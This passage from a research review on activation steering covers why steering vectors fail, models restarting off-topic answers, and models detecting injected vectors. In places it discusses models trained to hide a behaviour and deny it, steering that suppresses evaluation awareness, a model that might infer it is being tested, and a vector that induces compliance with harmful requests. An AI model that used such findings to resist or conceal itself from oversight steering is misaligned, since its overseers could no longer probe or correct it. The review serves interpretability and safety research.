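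*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also reports that the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which explains part of the unreliability. The vectors had less effect when the prompt contained an extra instruction, whether it supported the behaviour or opposed it. If the models were counteracting vectors that contradict the text, only an opposing instruction should have weakened the effect, although a supportive one may have left the vectors little room to increase the behaviour.

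Braun and colleagues measured these reversals in Llama 2 7B. For each of 36 behaviours, they made a steering vector from 250 questions, tested it on 500 others, and recorded how much it raised the intended answer's score relative to the alternative's. Steering lowered this relative score on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another. Correction should shrink a change towards zero. Later layers would have to overshoot to reverse it, and they would have to do this on half the questions about one behaviour but hardly any about another.

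Braun and colleagues also found that vectors for the same behaviour pointed in very different directions when the prompt format changed. Some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet the formats worked about equally well. If two such vectors work only through one direction that they share equally, and the rest of each is unrelated, then each has a similarity of √0.07 ≈ 0.26 to the shared direction. Most of each vector would then have nothing to do with the behaviour.

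Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Models usually do these tasks well after seeing a few worked examples. A function vector is meant to replace these examples. To make one, researchers average the output of each selected attention head when the examples are present, then sum the averages. They add the vector to the model's residual stream as it processes a prompt without examples.

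With the original settings, function vectors reached 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of model and task combinations. Searching for the best strength and number of heads raised that share to 52%. In 24% of combinations, even the best setting recovered less than half the accuracy. The search included strengths up to 64 times the original, so a component that cancelled a fixed share of the vector can't easily explain these failures. Some vectors were incomplete. In one Mistral model, the vector for capitals became effective only when it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

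*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Prompting averaged 0.894, while DiffMean, the usual steering vector made by subtracting average activations, averaged 0.239 even with the best strength for each concept.

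In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended this comparison to 23 methods and 15 measures. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The table shows some of their results for 50 concepts in the smaller Gemma model, compared with the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
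| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (learned vectors at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR (learned vector at one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ReFT-r1 (another learned vector at one layer) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR put the concept into answers more strongly than prompting did, but the answers were less relevant to the question. DiffMean was much less successful at adding the concept. It still noticeably reduced relevance and fluency, so the steering clearly affected the output.

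### Four possible causes

Error correction is one possible explanation when a steering vector fails. The vector also may not match the direction the model uses for the behaviour, or it may push the activation off the manifold, into states that later layers handle badly. Or the direction may carry information that a researcher can read but no later component uses.

| Cause | Effect of a stronger push | Effect of changing the layer | Effect of changing the vector or path |
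| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Little happens at first, then the behaviour appears in normal text | Early pushes fade most, and repeating the push helps a lot | Little, unless correction is selective |
| Mismatched vector | Side effects grow with the behaviour, or instead of it | No general pattern | A better vector works at the same layer |
| Push off the manifold | The text breaks down | No general pattern | A path through natural states does less damage |
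| Readable but unused signal | The behaviour never appears | No layer works | Only a direction that the model uses works |

### Varying strength, layer and direction

In AxBench, stronger steering always made answers less relevant. The concept score rose with steering strength, but at the earlier layers it fell again when steering became too strong. This pattern fits steering pushing activations off the manifold better than it fits error correction. The strength at which answers degenerate can differ between models. At the same nominal strength in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), 17.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers degenerated, compared with none of Qwen 2.5's.

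Yang and colleagues found that some weak pushes also improved the model's scores on unrelated measures, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. A network that erased weak pushes would show neither effect.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) contains weak evidence of resistance. With one of its vectors, the steered behaviour appeared at a rate of 22% at strength 2, 59% at strength 4 and 99% at strength 6. If each step had raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the behaviour by the same amount, the rate at strength 6 would have been about 88%. An activation plateau would produce this kind of acceleration. But both of the study's measures of spoiled answers stayed at zero, even at strength 8, so overcoming any such resistance did not visibly damage the answers.

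If later layers absorb steering, early pushes should do worse, because more layers can remove them. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for DiffMean. In the smaller Gemma model, it scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. However, they chose the best strength separately for each layer, so a stronger push could have hidden some fading. Yang and colleagues found that steering at every layer helped, with a concept gain of 1.31 for A-PSR and 0.78 for its single-layer version. This would happen if layers removed part of each push, but pushes also add up when layers remove nothing.

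Changing only the direction had a large effect. ReFT-r1 adds its vector in the same way as DiffMean, and Wu and colleagues tested both at the same layers with the best strength for each. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, more than twice DiffMean's score. Selective correction would also favour the better vector. But making the vector a few per cent longer would offset the selectivity that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured, and researchers can easily do that when they tune the strength.

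Sparse-autoencoder features, which averaged only 0.165 in AxBench, steered better when researchers knew more about what they represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features in the larger Gemma model with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. For several subject areas, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement came from using simpler concepts, since prompting scores rose too. However, steering nearly caught up with prompting in how well the output expressed the concept, which suggests that bad labels had caused many of the earlier failures.

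Steering success also depends on the data used to build the vector. In *Genesis Steering*, vectors built from different selections of training examples produced the behaviour 70% to 99% of the time at strength 6.

### A signal that predicts mistakes but doesn't fix them

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a direction that reveals a model's mistakes can also correct them. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu defined "overthinking" as a long wrong answer to a question that the model got right at least 60% of the time. At layer 17, a linear classifier distinguished these answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then steered the model in 29 ways on 1,273 test questions, varying the vector, strength and layer, but none reliably improved its accuracy.

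The pushes affected the model's answers. In the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, 38% to 56% of the answers changed. Some would have changed anyway, because the model's words were sampled partly at random. But randomness can't explain why pushing along the general direction from incorrect to correct answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The model also used the overthinking direction, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on average.

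Liu attributes this to overlap between the direction and others the model needs to answer the question. On average, 88% of each error direction was shared with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers. The direction might also be a necessary part of correct reasoning, and Liu's data are consistent with both explanations. Both are forms of mismatch, and neither requires the model to correct the intervention.

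A constant vector is also badly suited to this task, because the right option differs from question to question. In Liu's steered runs, the answers shifted towards a single option, which made up 33% to 52% of them. A small network that computed a different vector for each activation worked better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Taking the most common of ten unsteered answers raised it by 7.4 points, so the model could often find the right answer without new knowledge.

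### Curved paths and conditional pushes

If a model represents a quantity along a curve, pushing its activation in a straight line can change other things as well. Sarfati and colleagues showed this in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) with Llama 3.2 1B, which read a long series of random numbers and predicted the next one. The straight push changed the average of the predicted numbers but also made them more spread out. Moving the activation along the curve that the model's own activations followed changed the average while keeping the spread roughly constant.

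Moving the activation along a curved path is not enough by itself to make steering work well. Yang and colleagues tested FLAS, which trains a network to move the activation, choosing a new direction at each step. FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06, compared with 0.31 for DiffMean, but its gain fell to 0.47 when the instructions were in other languages. Spherical Steering, which rotates the activation towards a target without changing its length, and ODESteer, which follows a learned path in several steps, each improved the overall score by less than 0.1.

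Another option is to intervene only when something has gone wrong. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) compared attention-head outputs from correct and incorrect solutions to find a few directions in each head associated with error. While the model writes, the method measures how far each selected head has moved along these directions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the method removes some or all of that movement and leaves the rest of the head's output unchanged.

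The conditional method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 47.8% to 53.0%. Two methods with fixed directions reached 49.8% and 50.6%. On one programming test, the fixed methods lowered accuracy from 56.2% to about 55%, while the conditional method raised it to 57.4%. The differences are small, and the lead over the better fixed method on MATH-500 is only 12 problems, but they suggest that fixed steering sometimes fails because it disturbs steps that were already right.

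### Are larger models harder to steer?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered how often Llama 2 models declined harmful requests. The effect was smaller in larger models, and they fitted it with

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x),

where y is the largest effect at any layer and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7-billion model, 0.09 for the 13-billion model and 0.08 for the 70-billion model. Almost the whole decline therefore comes between the two smallest models. A curve with three adjustable constants can also pass exactly through three points like these, so the fit says little about models of other sizes.

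Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. This could be dilution rather than correction. They left stronger vectors and steering at several layers to future work. Those experiments could show whether the larger models resisted steering or just needed more of it.

Steering can also seem to fail in larger models because of how researchers score it. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that steering for truthfulness worked poorly beyond 7 billion parameters because larger models more often replied "I have no comments", which lowered their informativeness scores. When the researchers added a few worked examples to the prompt, steering improved truthfulness at every size up to 65 billion.

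Wu and colleagues' results don't show a general decline in steering with model size either. At the earlier of the two layers in each Gemma model, DiffMean scored 0.297 in the smaller model and 0.322 in the larger one, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.630. At the later layers, both methods did somewhat worse in the larger model. Prompting improved from about 0.7 to 1.07, so steering fell further behind prompting mainly because the larger model was better at following instructions. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors, which replace an activation instead of adding to it, worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B on three language tests, one of which the model already passed 98.6% of the time.

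*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* comes closest to showing that larger models resist steering. In its test, the larger Gemma 3 models became incoherent before steering could make them call a caracara an owl. But the steering vector came from a single pair of sentences, one calling the bird an owl and the other a hawk, when the right answer was falcon. The author also tried two other questions on the three smaller models, this time with the right answer in each pair. Again, larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that changed the answer without ruining their ability to code.

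Commenters on the post recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. One argued that larger models may have more complex manifolds, which steering in a straight line leaves more easily. Another had used a method based on model weights to steer Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and found no clear limit. The author replied that a specific false fact may be unusually hard to produce, but was still worried by the difference between model sizes.

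The author attributes the failure to redundant recall, in which components in several layers each retrieve "falcon", so a push at one layer doesn't affect the later retrievals. Researchers could test this by comparing what the later components write with and without the push. Under redundant recall, they would write the same thing both times, whereas components that correct errors would write more in favour of "falcon" when the push was present.

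Results from steering facts may also not apply to evaluation awareness, the post's main concern. The author suspects that a well-known fact is harder to override than a vague inference, such as that a conversation is a test. The author says that steering with contrasting prompts has a good reputation for reducing evaluation awareness and that more refined methods seem to work on the most advanced Claude models, but gives no measurements for either.

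### Steering through whole conversations

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that McKenzie and colleagues saw restart its answers under steering. In their honesty test, the prompt described a mistake the model had supposedly made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in code, and told the model to deflect questions about the mistake. A judge model scored the steered answers at about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty and 87 to 89 for coherence. Steering worked best around layer 26 of 80, so its effect survived more than 50 later layers.

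This is evidence against general absorption. It also shows that a vector can override an instruction in the text, though that text described the mistake truthfully, which gave the vector some support.

The effect lasted through five-turn conversations for honesty and ten-turn conversations for compassion, and Herbster and colleagues replicated the main results in Qwen3.6-27B. Each honest answer becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes the effect's persistence less impressive. Constant steering made the model repeat itself, and in the compassion test its answers became less coherent over time.

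Two conditional methods reduced these problems. One measures ρ, the activation's component along the honesty direction, and raises it to a target s only if it is below a threshold m. If m is 1 and s is 3, the method adds 2.5 units of the direction at a token with ρ = 0.5 and nothing at a token with ρ = 1.4. This method raised the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a game where "impostors" win by deceiving the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%.

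Herbster and colleagues also steered models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI agent investigating these models discovered the hidden behaviour about 80% to 90% of the time with their steering methods, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool. The earlier tool's lower success was therefore due to its vector or how it applied that vector, not a limit of the models.

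The honesty vector still worked after further training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the original model's vector then raised the score to 79.4%, almost the level that the original model reached with steering.

This doesn't settle whether fine-tuning would undo steering that developers build into a model's weights. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant to one layer's output, so a developer could store the vector there. Later training could change that constant or adjust other layers to cancel it. Herbster and colleagues kept their vector outside the model and added it only after fine-tuning, so learning to cancel it would not have reduced the training error. If the steering were on during fine-tuning, cancelling the vector would reduce the error wherever the steering conflicted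 with the training examples.

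## Do models notice steering and correct it as they write?

Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector kept its effect on Llama 3.3 70B through whole conversations. But when McKenzie and colleagues steered the same model off topic, it sometimes restarted its answer, which they call endogenous steering resistance. The restart could come from a mechanism that detects the disturbance in the activations, or from the model reading the off-topic words it has just written.

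### How often models restart

McKenzie and colleagues asked the model 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation, and boosted one sparse-autoencoder feature at every token while it answered. They excluded features for abstract ideas and features already active in normal answers to the question. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. The judge model counted a new attempt only when the answer explicitly started over.

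Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and about half of these restarts improved the answer, which gives the overall rate of 3.8%. The four smaller Llama and Gemma models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers. None of the five models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. The effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features, because vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6%, though in only 278 answers.

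The gap between the models may be due to where they were steered rather than to their size. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70B model at 41% of its depth, partly because restarts were clearer there, and the other models at 48% to 62%. This left the 70B model with a larger share of its layers in which the steering could be corrected.

Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Stronger steering made the text repetitive, and weaker steering left little to correct. The study can't show how often models recover without mentioning it, because a second judge, which looked for gradual recovery, gave high scores to many answers that a human rater thought had hardly recovered.

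### Reading the text is enough

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether restarts depend on the disturbed activations. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them as its own, with steering off. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the excerpt, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and only about half of the restarts improved the answer.

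The comparison exaggerates the difference in how often the model restarts. Excerpts came only from answers that stayed off topic long enough, which excluded questions on which the steered model corrected itself early. But the main result doesn't depend on this comparison. An unsteered model restarts when it is given off-topic text, so a restart is not evidence that the model has detected the steering.

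Steering may even hide the error from the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefilled a response from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before the word, the model more often said that it had intended the word. Injecting a vector for another word had less effect, as did injecting the "bread" vector afterwards. If Llama checks its own words in a similar way, a steering vector that is active while it writes would make the off-topic text look intended. That could be one reason the steered model restarts less often.

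### What keeps the answer on topic

After a successful restart, the model writes a more relevant answer even though the vector is still pushing it off topic. On-topic text alone might explain this, since a model tends to stay on the topic of what it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation with 447 successful restarts, comparing the relevance scores of three kinds of steered text.

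| Text that the judge scored | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Steered answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| What the steered model actually wrote after restarting | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the text after the restart, accounts for just under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues treat the rest of the improvement as the main thing to explain. The model's own correction might guide it better than an ordinary on-topic passage does, or restarting might engage a mechanism that counters the vector.

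Selection could explain the difference more simply. The 447 episodes include only second attempts that scored higher than the first, whereas the continuations in the middle row were not filtered this way. Suppose that first attempts always score 30, and that second attempts score 20 or 80 with equal probability. Second attempts then average 50, but those that improve on the first average 80, so selection alone adds 30 points. The real effect could also be large, since only about half of the steered model's restarts helped. The middle row is also at a disadvantage because its scored text begins after a passage that may already have answered the question. A fairer test would return to each restart phrase, let the steered model write several new continuations, and score all of them.

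### Features, prompts and training

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They paired the model's normal answers with the wrong questions and found 26 features whose activity differed between right and wrong pairings. They set these features to zero during steering, and did the same with random features that were active about as often and as strongly.

| Condition in Llama 3.3 70B | Answers with a restart | Answers that improved after one |
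| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, with a prompt to stop and return to the topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by a quarter, so most restarts still happened without them. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched texts than on matched ones, so the set isn't a clean detector of off-topic text. On a new set of questions, removing either half reduced restarts by a similar amount. But that follow-up had only about 240 answers per condition, with 12 successful restarts when no features were removed and 7 to 9 after the removals, so it can't show much about the individual groups. The researchers found the features by mismatching texts, without any steering, so the features' role in restarts fits a process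 that compares the answer with the question.

Telling the model in the prompt to stop if it noticed itself going off topic made restarts four times as common, but the share that helped stayed at about half. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B had a similar effect. In the training examples, the response went off topic, admitted it and then answered properly, and the model was trained only on the text from the admission onward. With more of these examples, it restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Instructions and examples can therefore produce the words of a correction without making the model better at resisting the steering vector. The fine-tuning was done with steering off, and training with it on might give a different result.

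### Can a model tell that someone has injected a vector?

A model might also detect a vector before it affects the text. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. A detection counted only if the model said yes before mentioning the injected concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection when there was none. The vectors didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. Sometimes detection came only after the concept had appeared in the text. In one trial with a vector for amphitheatres, a model denied any injection, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself with "wait, that's odd".

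Hahami and colleagues found that this kind of test fails in Llama 3.1 8B. Their strongest injection at the first layer raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 when they asked about an injection, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999), so the apparent detection was just a general push towards "yes".

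The same model picked out the altered sentence from ten with 88% success, which a push towards "yes" can't explain. It could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head at layer 3 increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses its ordinary machinery for processing text, not a special circuit for monitoring itself. A vector added that early is also much like a change in the words, which the model would have to register anyway.

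Larger open models do better on the yes-or-no question, but they seem to detect only that something is unusual. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, the models reported an injection in 54% and 32% of coherent answers, respectively, with no false alarms in a small number of control trials. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever concept was injected. At many layers, Qwen was also just as likely to say yes when asked about an injection into a different model.

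In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept, without editing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when they had a separate option for reporting manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

A model can also deny that it was steered when its activations contain evidence of the steering. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it had been steered. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect steering, compared with 0.8% when the prompt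 included the document but the model had not been steered. The signal was much stronger in the middle and later layers, but the last two or three layers weakened it. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so how well a model seems to detect steering depends heavily on the prompt.

### From detection to a report

A detector could be the first stage of error correction if later components used its signal to cancel the vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this signal through Gemma 3 27B. Features in the later layers, which the study calls gates, normally make the model answer "No" when asked about an injection. An injected vector activates many earlier features, each responding to some directions, and these features together suppress the gates. The most important gate is most active when there is no vector, and for many concepts, injecting the vector in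 either direction makes it less active. Restoring the top 200 gates to their normal activity with the vector still present reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

This circuit changes the model's answers about the vector. The study gives no evidence that it also removes the vector, and the circuit seems to develop for reasons other than removing it. The version of Gemma without instruction training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training to refuse requests partly hides the ability. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

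Lederman and Mahowald describe content-blind detection, in which a model detects that something is wrong but not what it is. This would not be enough to cancel a steering vector, because it carries no information about the vector's direction. At most, it could prompt the model to start again.

### Better detection, weaker resistance

If detection led to correction, training a model to detect steering vectors should make it harder to steer. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injections and name the injected concept. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms. The models had learned to recognise a certain family of directions. Gemma 2 9B detected almost none of the vectors built by methods that produce quite different directions.

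Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Training had made all five easier to steer. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers that followed the vector rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Some of the untrained models' apparent resistance arose because strong steering made their answers incoherent, which counted as a failure to steer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. So these results show that a model can report a vector accurately and still follow it, but they don't show that detection itself weakens resistance.

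In Gemma 2 9B, the disturbances caused by different vectors gradually turned towards one shared direction over the later layers. Their average similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at the last layer. The disturbances left their original directions without disappearing, which may also have happened to the fading vectors in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Correction in the text or in the activations?

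An attractor in activation space should remove small disturbances most completely, before they reach the text. Restarts instead occur when steering is strong enough to produce visibly wrong sentences, and off-topic sentences can trigger them without any steering. Restarting is therefore best understood as a text-level process, in which the model reads its answer, compares it with the question and writes a correction. This is a form of error correction, but it provides little evidence about whether layers correct their own activations.

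The text a model has already written may keep it on or off topic. On-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely, as the rise from 8.7 to 30.4 shows, so a model that has returned to the question has some protection against the steering vector. But off-topic text also tends to continue, and over 90% of the steered answers never restarted, even though their first attempts were mostly poor.

Both processes could operate at once. To test whether restarting engages a mechanism that opposes the vector, researchers could run the model on the text after a restart with the vector on and off, measure how far apart the two residual streams are at later layers, and compare that gap with the gap on ordinary on-topic text. If there is such a mechanism, the gap should be smaller after a restart. If the model corrects itself only in response to the words already written, the gap should be about the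 same. McKenzie and colleagues found that the 26 features stayed about twice as active after a restart as in answers that never needed one. That could mean the model was still suppressing the vector, or just that the corrected answers still contained off-topic material. The corrected answer about probability, for instance, included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

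### Reasoning models and safety steering

None of these studies tested whether a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, resists steering. Such models often correct themselves in ordinary use, so they may well restart more often than Llama 3.3 70B. Rivera and Africa trained one, QwQ 32B, to detect injections with 94.8% accuracy, but left it out of their resistance tests. Lederman and Mahowald switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

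There is slightly more evidence on safety-relevant steering. Rivera and Africa used a vector that makes models comply with harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 32B complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often after detection training than before it, at every steering strength they tried. Most of this increase was damage from the training itself, which raised compliance from 1% to 23% even without steering. The trained model again showed no sign of using detection to resist the steering.

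McKenzie and colleagues leave safety-relevant steering to future work, but their choice of features suggests that models may not correct it. They excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. A vector that suppresses evaluation awareness is abstract in this sense. Unlike a vector that makes an answer about fitted sheets turn to body positions, it may leave nothing in the text to trigger a restart.

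A model could also undermine such a vector by detecting it and inferring that someone is testing the model. In most detection experiments, however, researchers told the model in the prompt that injections might occur. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Opus 4.1 is now more than a year old, and Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models of the time were the best at detecting injections.

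## What intervention experiments can and cannot show

Researchers usually draw one of four conclusions from an intervention, depending on whether they ablated or steered and whether the output changed. Correction and compensation make effects smaller, so they mainly undermine conclusions drawn from an unchanged output. An intervention can also produce activations that never occur on natural text, and these can make effects larger, which undermines conclusions drawn from a changed output.

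| Result | Usual conclusion | Other possible causes | What still follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation has no effect | The part is unimportant | A backup, a counterweight, or correction of a small loss | The model can do without the part on these texts |
| Ablation has an effect | The part does the job | The replacement value misled later layers | Later layers respond to the difference between the part's output and the replacement |
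| Steering works | The model uses this direction for the behaviour | The push activated a path that natural text never activates | This push controls the behaviour on the tested texts |
| Steering fails | The model resists, or lacks the concept | The vector misses the model's own direction, or ruins the text first | This vector doesn't work at the layers and strengths tried |

The weaker conclusions are enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to prune an attention head only needs to know that the model can work without it, and one who wants to change a behaviour only needs an intervention that works. A safety audit usually has to find the parts that normally produce a behaviour, and none of the four results is enough by itself to identify them.

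### A main part and a backup

Suppose a model has to choose between two names. The main component adds 2 to the correct name's margin over the other, and unrelated components add 0.3. A backup component adds 1.6 minus 0.7 times the main component's contribution, which comes to 0.2 in the intact model.

| Experiment | Main part | Backup | Others | Margin | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
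| Intact model | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | – |
| Main part ablated | 0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Backup ablated | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Main part ablated, backup frozen at 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The main part contributes 2, or 80%, of the margin, but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.6 (24%). Ablating the backup alone lowers it by 0.2 (8%), so a researcher who kept only parts with a drop of at least 1 would dismiss both. Ablating both together lowers the margin by 2.2, which is 1.4 more than the sum of the separate drops, because the backup's output rises by 1.4 when only the main part is ablated. If the backup is frozen at its original output, ablating the main part lowers the margin by the full 2.

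A joint drop in performance that exceeds the sum of the separate drops doesn't prove that there is a backup. Two ablations might together push later layers into a state they handle badly, although each alone does little harm. To check, researchers can ablate the main part together with an unrelated part of similar size. If the cause is general damage, the joint drop for that pair should also exceed the sum of its separate drops.

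The compute needed to test every combination grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search, but only once someone has identified the main part. That part's direct effect is a better starting point than its ablation effect, because researchers can calculate the direct effect from the intact model. In the example, the direct effect is the full 2.

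### What to put in place of the missing output

Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement value carries no information about the current text. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, as does their own method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average. They proved that no other total ablation can do less damage on average, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over many constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from another total method must therefore come from spoofing.

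Researchers can also use counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a closely matched text, such as the same sentence with different names, and so keeps most of the context consistent. On the GPT-2 name task, optimal ablation's ranking of components was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. But many behaviours have no obvious matched text, and a replacement that depends on the current text may keep some of the information it is supposed to remove.

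Optimal ablation protects against exaggerating a component's importance, but it can still miss that importance. The search for a replacement constant measures damage after later components have reacted, so it favours constants for which backup components compensate well. A large effect under optimal ablation is therefore strong evidence that a component matters, but a small effect, like any other null result, does not show that the component is unimportant.

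The choice of replacement value can still decide a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. Under resample ablation, they had a small but significant advantage in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it disappeared in most models and reversed in two. With resample ablation alone, the circuits would have seemed specialised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation as a check.

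### States the model never enters

An intervention can produce an unnatural activation even when every number in it comes from a natural activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures for three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it between two texts changes the output as intended.

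Leaving the natural region is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also give an example in which it isn't. A small network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The usual steering vector is the average A activation minus the average B activation, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

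| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
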